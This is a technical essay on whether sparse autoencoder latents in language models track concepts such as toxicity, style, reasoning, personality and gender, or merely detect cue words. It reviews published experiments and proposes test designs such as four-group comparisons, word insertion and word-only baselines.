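Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxicity latents to make language models write less toxic text. They used public autoencoders for two layers each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and ran it through the model and the autoencoder. They kept the five latents with the highest activations and, separately, the ten that fired on the most tokens. They read the automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia and discarded latents that looked irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer for each selection method.

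This procedure strongly favors word latents. Every term in the sequence is a cue word, so a latent for one common swear word can reach a high activation and pass the first rule, while a latent for veiled threats or contempt has nothing to activate on. The sequence also includes no harmless text for comparison and no friendly uses of swear words. The manual check would remove a latent for plural nouns, but a latent described as "profanity" would pass whether or not its activation depended on hostility.

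The rule based on the number of tokens favors broader latents, since a latent for a single word fires on only a few of the terms. Goyal and colleagues report that latents chosen this way reduced toxicity more. A latent for swearing in general probably covers more of what a model might write than a latent for one word, but it could still be detecting only vocabulary.

To steer a model, the researchers multiplied a latent's decoder column by the latent's highest recorded activation and a strength between 0.5 and 2.5, then subtracted the result from the activations. They applied this to every token, to every token of texts that activated the latent, or only to the tokens that activated it. They used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated up to 20 tokens after each, and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

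| Intervention | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the latents to zero | toxicity fell by about 0.14 | toxicity fell by about 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Subtracting one latent's direction at every token, high strength | toxicity near zero in layer 5, but almost all text incoherent | toxicity down to 0.11, with fluency largely unchanged |

At the higher strengths, steering reduced toxicity more than the competing methods, by up to 20 per cent. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed the same, with the largest drop about six per cent. Steering was a practical success on Gemma, which became much less toxic and stayed about as fluent as before. GPT-2's near-zero toxicity is less impressive because its output was incoherent, and incoherent text is unlikely to be insulting.

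These results don't show whether the latents represent hostility or only detect swear words. Removing swear words from a model's output lowers its score on a classifier that relies on them, even if the output is just as contemptuous. Only a test on hostile text without swearing could distinguish the two, and Goyal and colleagues didn't run one. They list their focus on profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks as a limitation and say that their selection may overlook latents for toxicity that depends on context.

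One of Goyal and colleagues' checks suggests that the latents do respond to words. They asked an instruction-tuned Gemma model about the history of swear words and why slurs are harmful, and steered it only at tokens that activated a latent. The model answered much as before, but some mentions of the words were censored or altered. The latents must have activated during these harmless exchanges, probably on the words themselves. Goyal and colleagues consider this the ideal outcome. It may be for a filter, but a toxicity monitor built on the same latents would raise a false alarm on a lesson about slurs.

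Their results for wider autoencoders fit this reading too. Steering Gemma with the best single latent left toxicity 0.062 higher on average when the latent came from an autoencoder with 65,000 latents rather than 16,000. When they added the directions of all the selected latents in a layer, the gap shrank to 0.01. The wider autoencoder evidently split its representation of toxicity among several latents. Each could cover different swear words or different contexts for swearing, but we can't tell which from the steering scores.

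In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that latents reflect meaning and function and are less sensitive to wording than measures based on the text. They had a language model identify the latents relevant to a task, found those that a training dataset failed to activate, and generated new texts that activated them. Adding these texts improved toxicity detection. But the method would also help if many of the latents were word detectors. It keeps a generated text when the latent fires strongly enough, so a latent that detects a word would let through texts containing that word. A classifier trained on these texts would see more varied insults, which should improve it anyway.

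### Profanity as a part of toxicity or a confound

If toxicity divides into narrower concepts, as Härle and colleagues suggest, a profanity latent is a good detector with too broad a label. Perspective's definition partly supports this view, since swearing can be rude and drive people away even when the writer means no harm. Some datasets already divide it similarly. HateXplain, which *SMARTER* also uses, labels 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. A profanity latent could reasonably rank first for "offensive" there, but it would be worrying if the same latent ranked first for "hateful".

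On the opposing view, profanity is a confound, correlated with the toxicity label but not part of what the label is supposed to mean. The biases that Gehman and colleagues describe support this. If a detector flags African American English more often because of its vocabulary, counting that vocabulary as part of toxicity would make the detector's error part of the definition.

Both views can be right about different words. One way to tell is to change only the word and see how much of the style or toxicity remains. Removing "idiot" from "You're an idiot" removes the insult, so the hostility comes from the word. A death threat, however, is still a death threat without its swear word. Changing "shall" to "will" in "Tell him he shall not speak with me" makes the line slightly more modern but leaves most of its style, and adding "shall" to a lease doesn't make the lease Shakespearean.

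The purpose of the detector matters as well:

| Purpose | Would a word latent do? |
|---|---|
| Hide swearing in a children's game | Yes, a profanity latent detects exactly what the owner wants to hide |
| Find threats and harassment | No, many contain no swearing |
| Moderate a forum whose members swear freely | No, most of its alarms would be false |
| Separate Shakespeare's lines from modern paraphrases | Only in part, since most lines lack the obvious archaic words |
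| Distinguish Shakespeare from other playwrights of his time | No, they used the same archaic words |
| Find archaic prose in a legal archive | Not one for "shall", which modern contracts and statutes also use |

The first use needs a latent that responds to every swear word, including unusual spellings, but the latent doesn't have to detect hostility. "Profanity" is an accurate label for that latent, whereas "toxicity" would mislead someone who relied on the label to find threats.

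The purpose also determines how rare the concept will be. About 22 per cent of the prompts that Härle and colleagues used were toxic, and over half the alarms from their best toxicity latents were correct. Suppose a moderator used these latents on a website where only 1 per cent of messages were toxic, and the latents fired on toxic and harmless text at the same rates as before. Fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms from the ordinary autoencoder's latent would be correct, and fewer than 4 per cent of those from the conditioned latent.

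## Testing a latent by inserting words and rewriting text

When a concept and its cue word usually occur together, labelled data can't show which of them makes a latent fire. Researchers can separate the two by adding the word to text that lacks the concept, or by rewording text that has the concept to remove the word while keeping the concept.

### Four groups of texts

The basic design uses four groups of texts: some have both the concept and the cue word, some have only one of them, and some have neither. The researcher runs every text through the language model and the autoencoder and records how often the latent fires in each group. These are invented firing rates for two latents:

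| Latent | Both | Concept only | Word only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The word effect is the change in the firing rate when the word is present, averaged over texts with and without the concept. The concept effect is the same calculation with the roles swapped:

$$\text{word effect} = \frac{(r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{concept}}) + (r_{\text{word}} - r_{\text{neither}})}{2}$$

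$$\text{concept effect} = \frac{(r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{word}}) + (r_{\text{concept}} - r_{\text{neither}})}{2}$$

Latent A has a word effect of $(0.92+0.93)/2 = 0.925$ and a concept effect of $(0.01+0.02)/2 = 0.015$, so it is a lexical proxy. Latent B has a word effect of 0.10 and a concept effect of 0.70, so it mostly follows the concept, although the word makes it a little more likely to fire.

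An ordinary labelled dataset would hardly distinguish latents A and B. Suppose the word appears in 90 per cent of texts with the concept and 5 per cent of texts without it. Latent A then has a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent and latent B has 89 per cent, so contrastive selection would rank A, the lexical proxy, first. If the word were equally common in both classes, A's balanced accuracy would fall to 51 per cent and B's to 85 per cent.

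The two averages can obscure the fact that a latent needs both the word and the concept. If it fires at a rate of 0.90 with both present, 0.05 with either alone and 0.02 with neither, both effects come to 0.44, which could suggest that the latent partly follows each. A latent for hostile swearing might behave like this, firing on a swear word in a threat but not in a congratulation. It would raise few false alarms but miss threats without swearing, so it is worth reporting all four rates as well as the effects.

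The test doesn't need much text. With 100 texts in each group, the standard error of latent B's effects is about 0.035, which is small compared with the difference between 0.10 and 0.70.

### Building the groups for Shakespeare and toxicity

Statutes are a convenient source of modern text with "shall", but they have longer sentences and more formal vocabulary than the modern paraphrases of Shakespeare. If the paraphrases were the group with neither the style nor the word, a latent for formal prose would fire more on the statutes and seem to respond to "shall".

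A safer test uses each statutory sentence twice, once as written and once with "must" in place of "shall". Any difference in the latent's value then comes from that one word. Sentences from Shakespeare can be tested the same way by changing "shall" to "will". The two versions of each sentence also have nearly the same length, which matters when the score is the maximum over tokens.

Statutes are less suitable for measuring the concept effect because they differ from the plays in subject as well as style. The researcher could instead add "shall" to the modern paraphrases, as in "Tell him he shall not talk to me". This keeps the subject the same, but "shall" makes the sentence a little more old-fashioned, so the style isn't completely absent. Using both kinds of text would show whether the result depends on the choice of text.

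The concept-only group has to exclude every known cue word. A latent for "thou" fires on many of Shakespeare's lines that don't contain "shall", so it would look like a concept latent if the researcher excluded only "shall". A large concept effect therefore rules out only the excluded words as the cause.

For toxicity, the four groups could be threats with and without a swear word, and congratulations with and without the same word. People would need to label these texts, because an automatic classifier may count friendly swearing as toxic.

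### Inserting a latent's most activating words

The four-group test needs a list of cue words for each latent. Ma and colleagues took these words from the latent's own activations, which is faster than writing lists by hand for hundreds of latents. They averaged the latent's activation over every occurrence of each token in their reasoning texts, then ranked the tokens by this average. They did the same for sequences of two and three tokens. To prevent one unusual occurrence from putting a token or sequence at the top, they required at least five occurrences for single tokens, three for pairs and two for triples.

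They then added the top-ranked tokens to ordinary web text that contains no worked reasoning. For each latent, they compared 500 unchanged passages of 64 tokens with 500 passages containing the added tokens. Four of their eight strategies add three single tokens, for example at the start of the passage, scattered through it or in place of random words. The other four add pairs or triples, and some of these include the words that usually come before the activating token.

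Cohen's d measures how far the insertion raised the latent's values. Each latent's class depends on whichever strategy had the largest effect:

| Class | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 |

The first three classes also require statistical significance, but with 500 passages on each side, a d of 0.2 already has a p-value of about 0.002, so effect size alone determines the class. Taking the best of eight strategies could inflate the results slightly, but an effect of 0.2 is over three standard errors and would rarely arise by chance even in eight attempts.

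### How many latents respond to inserted words

Ma and colleagues ran the procedure in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking statistic. In the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of the candidate latents were at least weakly token-driven. In the other eight, the share ranged from 43 to 96 per cent. The next table omits the two configurations that tested other ranking statistics, which had shares of 95 and 96 per cent.

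| Model | Configurations | Token-driven | At least weakly token-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1–2% | 43–56% |

Inserting a few words often had a large effect in the Gemma 3 models, but most of the effects were weak in the Gemma 2 models.

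A weak effect is poor evidence that a latent is a lexical proxy. Inserting words into text without the concept compares only two of the four groups in the design, the word-only group and the group with neither. For the invented latent B, the rates in these groups are 0.15 and 0.05, giving a Cohen's d of 0.34. Latent B would therefore count as weakly token-driven, although its concept effect is seven times its word effect. Excluding the weak class lowers the share of latents counted as token-driven from 45–90 per cent to 29–75 per cent across the 14 main configurations. The lower range is still large, and it is a better estimate of how many latents depend heavily on words.

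Ma and colleagues compared latent activations in one layer of Gemma-3-12B on plain web text, web text with inserted words, and reasoning text. The means were 417, 550 and 558, so the insertions raised the average almost to the level for reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. A few latents with very large values probably dominate the means, and the typical latent seems to have responded less to the inserted words than to reasoning text.

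In the same layer, putting the words at the start of the passage was the most effective strategy for 70 per cent of the latents, and strategies that kept the surrounding context were rarely the best. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the words alone are usually enough to activate the latent. That is reasonable, but three unconnected words at the start of a passage also make odd text. They can also affect the whole passage, whereas words in the middle can affect only what follows.

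The baseline was the same kind of text with nothing inserted, so some of the increase could come from disrupting the text rather than from the particular words. A control could insert three random words of similar frequency in the same places. If they raised a latent's values just as much, the increase would not be specific to its top words.

### Using a language model to look for counterexamples

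Some latents hardly respond to inserted words but still detect a turn of phrase or a way of organizing sentences. Ma and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for latents in the context-dependent class. They tested up to 20 latents from each configuration, 248 in total across the main configurations.

The search works as follows:

1. Gemini receives the latent's top tokens and several reasoning passages that strongly activate it, with the latent's value at each token.
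2. It proposes a pattern that the latent might detect.
3. It writes five texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning, and five rewrites of strongly activating passages that keep the meaning and the reasoning but change the words and grammar.
4. The researchers run all ten through the language model under study and record the latent's highest value on each.
5. The search repeats for up to ten rounds, and stops early once it has three valid counterexamples of each kind.

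Suppose the latent's highest value on the original reasoning passages is 100. A text without reasoning then counts as a false positive if the latent exceeds 50 on it, and a rewrite counts as a false negative if the latent stays below 5. Finally, Gemini describes what the latent appears to detect and classifies it as a genuine reasoning latent or a confound.

It judged none of the 248 latents genuine, with high confidence for 236. It also rejected all 117 that the researchers tested in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

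One latent in Gemma-3-4B fired on passages that planned an explanation of image captioning or chatbots. According to Gemini, the latent detects sentences that open with a purpose and continue with words such as "first" and "need to". It also fired strongly on advice to tourists about crossing a jungle to reach a temple, and it stopped firing on the original passages when Gemini reworded them without that construction. Another latent fired on text about handling parts of a task "separately" or "individually", including instructions for packing china and ironing shirts.

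These look like real confounds, but the boundary of the concept is debatable, because someone who works out how to pack china safely is arguably reasoning about a practical task. Some of the rewrites also change more than the wording. In one original passage, the writer plans to first identify the challenges of a computer system and then outline something for each. In the rewrite, spotting the challenges helps to find solutions, which loses the order of the steps. Gemini wrote these texts and also made the final judgment, so a check by people who hadn't seen the latent's activations would strengthen the result.

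As a supplementary test, Ma and colleagues amplified each of the top three latents from one layer while the model answered difficult questions. Two of the latents lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition, from 26.7 per cent to 20.0 per cent and 10.0 per cent, and the third didn't change it. All three lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers don't consider steering a reliable sign of whether a latent represents reasoning, because earlier work substantially raised scores on these tests with simple changes to the wording.

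### How strict the search is

A latent that follows a concept well could easily fail this test. The invented latent B fires on 15 per cent of word-only texts and misses 25 per cent of concept-only texts. Suppose Gemini's attempts to find valid false positives and valid false negatives succeeded at those same rates. Gemini gets 50 attempts at each over ten rounds. Even if it learned nothing from earlier rounds, it would have an almost 99 per cent chance of finding at least three of each.

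The finding that none of the 248 latents was genuine therefore means none was close to perfect. Counterexamples exist whether a latent fails on one text in a thousand or on half of them, so the finding doesn't establish the latents' error rates. For a monitor, those rates matter more than whether three counterexamples exist.

The length of the search gives some information about the rates. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and the search finished within two rounds for 75 per cent of them. That requires at least three successes in ten attempts for both kinds of text. If Gemini wrote at random, the search on latent B would finish that quickly only about 9 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because Gemini was looking for weaknesses, but most of the real latents seem to have been much easier to fool than latent B.

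The limit for false negatives is low, at 5 per cent of the latent's maximum. This is lenient in one way, because an 80 per cent drop from the maximum wouldn't count as a failure. But if the autoencoder sets small values to zero, a moderate drop can turn the latent off completely. When the cutoff is above 5 per cent of the latent's maximum, any rewrite that turns the latent off counts as a failure.

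The search also skipped every latent that responded even weakly to inserted words. Some of those could resemble latent B, and the study doesn't show how they behave when someone rewords the reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that a latent may respond to both a cue and an aspect of reasoning, and that many latents together may represent reasoning although no single one does.

### Adapting the tests to style and toxicity

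Ma and colleagues studied reasoning, so applying their results to Shakespeare or toxicity is an inference. A concept with one stable direction in the model's activations might well have a latent that passes the tests. The methods apply to other concepts more easily than the percentages do, but the rewriting test has to be adapted to each concept.

A rewrite that tests a latent for a style has to keep the style and drop the cue words, even if the meaning changes. A paraphrase that preserves only the meaning is the wrong test, because a good latent for Shakespeare's style should stop firing on a modern paraphrase of a line from *Twelfth Night*. A language model imitating Shakespeare may well use "thou" and "hath", so collecting real lines that contain none of the cue words is probably safer.

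Rewrites of toxic text have to stay toxic. If a language model removes the swear word from a threat but also turns the threat into a complaint, a latent that tracks toxicity should stop activating, yet the test would record a false negative. People could rate the hostility of each rewrite without seeing the latent's activations, and the researcher could discard any rewrites that had become milder.

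Inserting words is simpler, since a swear word fits naturally into many friendly sentences and "shall" into many legal ones. Using such sentences would also avoid the problem of unconnected words at the start of a passage.

### Latents that narrowly miss the top-k limit

A latent can stop firing on rewritten text even though its score has hardly changed, because a top-k autoencoder keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, and a small change in rank near the cutoff can turn one off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

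In one study, researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts, reviewed the paraphrases by hand, and checked which of the latents active on each original were still active on its paraphrase. Their main autoencoder read layer 8 of GPT-2 small and kept 128 of its 12,288 latents active at a time. Common latents, active on at least half of all inputs, stayed active 96 per cent of the time. Rare latents, active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, stayed active only 58 per cent of the time on one set of 148 pairs and 47 per cent on a larger set of 1,712.

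How far a latent's score was above the limit largely determined whether it survived. These are four of the eight ranges that Huang and colleagues report:

| Distance above the limit on the original text | Share inactive on the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| below 0.16 | 94% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 68% |
| 1.3 to 2.1 | 20% |
| above 4.5 | 0.6% |

The latents in the lowest range fell from an average rank of 120 on the original text to 156 on the paraphrase. They were still among the top 2 per cent of all latents, but a test that records only whether a latent fires would count them as inactive.

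Raising the limit on how many latents the autoencoder kept made rare latents less stable. Averaged over three autoencoder sizes, they stayed active on 64.5 per cent of paraphrases with a limit of 32 and on 49.7 per cent with a limit of 128. At the higher limit, more of the selected latents had scores close to the cutoff. The autoencoders of Härle and colleagues kept 2,048 latents, far outside the range tested here, so their latents may behave differently.

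These figures may not fully apply to other tests, because Huang and colleagues used GPT-2 for most of their experiments and averaged the activations over all tokens of a text before running the autoencoder. Most detection methods run it on each token and take the maximum. They also point out that some rare latents may properly represent wording, and these should stop activating when the text is paraphrased. In one of their examples, "musical entities that transcends language" became "a musical group that surpasses language barriers", so a latent for the word "transcends" should not activate on the new version.

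A near miss is a less likely explanation for the false negatives of Ma and colleagues, because they rewrote the passages that activated each latent most strongly, where its score was presumably well above any cutoff. Near misses are a more serious problem for tests that start from ordinary passages, which may activate the latent only weakly.

Two additions to a paraphrase test would help to separate near misses from dependence on a word. The researcher can record the latent's score before the autoencoder applies the limit, which shows whether the score fell a lot or only slightly. The researcher can also write two paraphrases of each text, one that keeps the cue word and one that drops it. If the latent stops firing on 40 per cent of the paraphrases that keep the word and 45 per cent of those that drop it, the word makes little difference, but if the shares are 5 and 90 per cent, the latent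 depends on the word.

### Personality latents on a reworded dataset

Some latents still separate two sets of texts after the texts have been thoroughly reworded. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for latents that represent the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology that includes extraversion and agreeableness. For each trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one gives the reaction of someone who scores high on the trait and the other gives the reaction of someone who scores low. They chose one latent per trait from an autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

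They then had another model paraphrase every pair and checked the same five latents again. All five still met the original selection thresholds:

| Trait | High-trait sentences that activate the latent, out of 500 | Low-trait sentences that activate it, out of 500 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 83% |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 80% |
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 66% |
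| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 65% |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 60% |

The balanced accuracies follow from the counts. Other percentages in the paper imply that the agreeableness latent fired on about 202 of the original high-trait sentences, so paraphrasing didn't reduce its firing. Paraphrasing did reduce the neuroticism latent's count, from about 322 to 252. These results don't look like those of five latents that each detect a single word.

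But the paraphrases kept much of each trait's vocabulary. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, "warm, empathetic support" becomes "gentle, understanding encouragement", and "kindness and hope" becomes "compassion and optimism". On the original sentences, the tokens that most often activated the agreeableness latent included "gently", "empathy", "compassion" and "encouragement". The paraphrase therefore replaced some words on that list with others on it. A latent that detects words related to kindness would pass this test as easily as one that represents agreeableness.

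A stronger test would include text that describes a kind act without any of those words, such as staying up all night with a sick friend, and text that uses the words without showing the trait, such as a dictionary entry for "compassion". The reworded dataset contains neither by design, so it can't supply the two groups in the four-group test that separate a concept from its vocabulary.

On the original data, the conscientiousness latent fired in about 347 high-trait sentences, and in 346 of them a full stop was among its most activating tokens. The low-trait sentences also end with full stops, so the latent can't simply be detecting them. The model's activation at the full stop holds information from the rest of the sentence, and the latent apparently responds to some of it.

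Tests that insert a latent's top tokens can also mislead because the token where a latent fires isn't always the one that causes it to fire. Adding full stops to ordinary text would probably not activate this latent, so the test would classify it as context-dependent. But the information that activates it at the full stop could still come from a few cue words earlier in the sentence.

### One word in different senses

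If a word has several meanings, a test can keep the word and change what it refers to without inserting anything. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test called PS-Eval, which has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same meaning, as in an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half the meanings differ, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer "space".

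The test compares the latents with the highest value at the shared word in each pair of sentences. Ideally, the strongest latent is the same when the word has the same meaning in both sentences and different when it doesn't. If the strongest latent only detected the word, it would be the same in every pair, and the accuracy would be 50 per cent. Latents chosen at random would also give 50 per cent, because they would almost never match. So accuracy has to be read together with how often the latents match among same-meaning pairs and among different-meaning pairs.

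Minegishi and colleagues report accuracy and the match rate for pairs with the same meaning for three public autoencoders. Since the two halves are equal in size, those figures determine the remaining column:

| Model | Accuracy | Same latent when the meaning is the same | Same latent when the meaning differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 70% |

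In Pythia and Gemma, pairs with different meanings were almost as likely to have the same strongest latent as pairs with the same meaning. Even in GPT-2 small, most pairs with different meanings had the same strongest latent. One would expect this if the strongest latent at a word usually represents the word itself.

Their own autoencoders for GPT-2 small separated meanings better from about the sixth layer on, which fits other evidence that early layers mostly hold information about the words themselves. The sparsity rule also mattered. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU had the best balance between matching the same meanings and not matching different ones, followed by JumpReLU and then top-k, so better reconstruction with fewer active latents didn't lead to better separation of meanings.

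Some latents did follow the meaning. Minegishi and colleagues computed which next words a latent's decoder column makes more likely. For "space" in the sentence about astronauts, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated". But the latent for "ball" in the sense of a dance seems to respond to the letters rather than the meaning, because its top continuations were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon".

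PS-Eval uses only the strongest latent, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge may reflect something other than the word's meaning. A latent that detects the word could be the strongest while a weaker one correctly tracks the sense. The scores therefore describe an autoencoder as a whole. To test one candidate latent, a researcher would record its value when the word is used in each sense, even if other latents are stronger.

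*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individual latents. It tests whether a method can detect a described concept in text, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Some of the test texts are "hard negatives", a kind of cue-only text. To make them, a language model lists phrases related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes text that uses them in an unrelated sense. For example, a hard negative for bridges over water could be text about the card game bridge.

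The hard negatives appear only in the test data, so methods that learn from labelled examples can't train on them. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at detection compared with simpler methods. One of the best was difference-in-means, which takes the average activation for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

This fits the view that many latents respond to words, but it doesn't isolate the problem. The overall results also include ordinary negatives and texts that have the concept, so a latent could do badly by missing the concept altogether. The concept descriptions come from automatic labels for the latents, so a latent with a wrong label would fail even if it detected some other concept perfectly. Reporting the false-alarm rate on the hard negatives separately would show how much of the shortfall comes from words in the wrong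 sense.

Testing with ambiguous words works better for some concepts than for others. "Pig" can be an insult or an animal, so a farm report can easily reveal that a supposed toxicity latent is detecting the word. But a swear word often has the same literal meaning in a friendly message as in a hostile one, and only the speaker's attitude differs. "Shall" also means much the same in a statute as in some of Shakespeare's commands. To test latents that fire on these words, the researcher needs texts that differ in attitude or style rather than in the word's dictionary sense.

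## Comparing with word-only baselines and deleting the cue

Inserting words and rewriting passages both require new texts for every concept. An easier control uses the labelled texts a researcher already has to test whether a latent gives any information about the concept beyond what a list of words gives.

### Classifiers that see only words

The simplest word-only baseline counts how often each word occurs in a text and computes the score

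$$s = b + \sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the count of word $j$, and training on the labelled texts sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. Word order makes no difference, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

Another baseline uses the language model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first block. A token's embedding $e_j$ is the same in every context. If a linear probe with weights $p$ reads the average embedding of a text with $n$ tokens, its score is

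$$p\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_j\,e_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_j\,(p\cdot e_j)$$

This is another weighted word count, in which each token's weight is $p\cdot e_j$. Words with similar embeddings get similar weights, which helps with words that are rare in the training texts. If this probe separates the two sets as well as a latent does, the latent's accuracy is not evidence that the latent uses context.

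Jiang and colleagues used latents to search for texts with a given property, such as a tone or a style of reasoning. One baseline was BM25, which ranks texts by how well their words match the query, and a language model first added related phrases to each query. Across six datasets of 10,000 texts each, ranking by latents generally matched or beat this baseline and several others. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the latents found a text that kept repeating "de la peur et", which has no word in common with the query. But BM25 doesn't learn from labelled texts, so a trained word-count classifier would be a harder baseline.

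### Comparing texts with the same cue words

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison. Take the two invented latents from the four-group test, where A was a lexical proxy and B mostly followed the concept. The cue word appeared in 90 per cent of texts with the concept and 5 per cent of the others. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Classifier | All texts | Texts with the word | Texts without the word | Combined with the word |
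|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 92.5% | 50% | 50% | |
| Latent A | 90% | 50.5% | 51% | 92.5% |
| Latent B | 89% | 85% | 85% | 93.9% |

The word alone classifies the full dataset better than either latent does. Adding latent B gains only 1.4 points because the word already classifies most of the texts correctly. The difference between the latents is obvious only when they are compared on texts that all contain the word, or on texts that all lack it.

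Real concepts have many cue words, and few texts contain exactly the same ones, so a researcher can instead group texts by their word-count classifier score and measure the latent's accuracy within each group. Some groups will have far more texts with the concept than without it, or the reverse. With 1,000 texts of each kind in the example, only 50 have the word without the concept, so latent B's firing rate of 0.15 on those texts would have a standard error of 0.05.

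A latent can track the concept and still classify texts less accurately than the full word list, because a classifier with a weight for each of the thousands of words that occur only in Shakespeare's originals has a large advantage over a single latent. A latent that adds predictive information beyond the words may still not track the concept, since it could be responding to punctuation or sentence length.

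### SHIFT and the Bias in Bios experiment

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier ignore a cue by switching off latents. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. They trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could learn to recognize either profession or gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

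In that test set, a classifier's accuracies on the two labels can average at most 75 per cent. Half of the biographies pair gender and profession as in training, so an answer is right about both or wrong about both. In the other half, every answer is right about exactly one. The probe for Pythia-70M scored 61.9 per cent on profession and 87.4 per cent on gender, an average almost exactly at the maximum, so when the two labels conflicted, its answer matched gender about three times out of four.

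Marks and colleagues call their remedy SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's performance on the biased training data, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still off.

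The effect in the first step is the change in the classifier's loss when a latent's value changes from $a$ to zero. Rerunning the model for every latent would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect from gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes with the latent's value. They averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and $a$. A faster estimate from a single gradient was too low in some early parts of the model. That could matter here because one would expect to find many word latents in early layers.

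The search found 67 latents in Pythia-70M, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. It found 46 in Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers judged 43 irrelevant. "Worst group" in the next table is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
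| No change | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random latents off | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, without using balanced labels. Marks and colleagues found and removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender by reading latents.

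### How much of the correction came from words

Other researchers re-examined the Pythia experiment in 2025, to see how much of this success required latents for anything more than words. Ten of the 55 rejected latents came from an autoencoder trained on the embeddings. These ten can't use context, because a token such as "she" has the same embedding in every biography. The biased probe scored 63 per cent in the re-analysis, and the interventions had these results:

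| Intervention | Accuracy on profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents off | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents off | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, new probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Switching off the ten embedding latents gained 22.6 points, switching off the other 45 gained 21, and switching off all 55 gained 25.5. The first two gains add up to far more than 25.5, so switching off either group must remove much of the same information. That makes sense, since the later layers' information about "she" starts from its embedding. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already reported nearly the same accuracies, 86 per cent for the embedding latents alone and 84 per cent for the later layers alone.

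The 45 later latents may not represent gender as a concept. A latent in layer 3 can still fire only on "she", and nobody tested these latents on biographies that reveal gender in other ways.

The method in the last row of the table uses no autoencoder. The re-analysis deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. The result matches SHIFT with retraining, which is the fair comparison because both classifiers were trained after the cue was removed. However, the match depends on the probe reading layer 1. At layer 4, which the original probe used, deleting the words gave only 86.5 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for SHIFT with retraining. Perhaps the activations at layer 4 encode the person's gender as inferred from the remaining text, though the re-analysis doesn't test this.

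Profession is also easy to predict from words. In a different language model, a probe on averaged embeddings reached 89 per cent after training on balanced data, and 92.7 per cent after training on the biased data with gendered words removed. The task therefore amounts to separating two sets of words, so an autoencoder with only word latents could do well on it.

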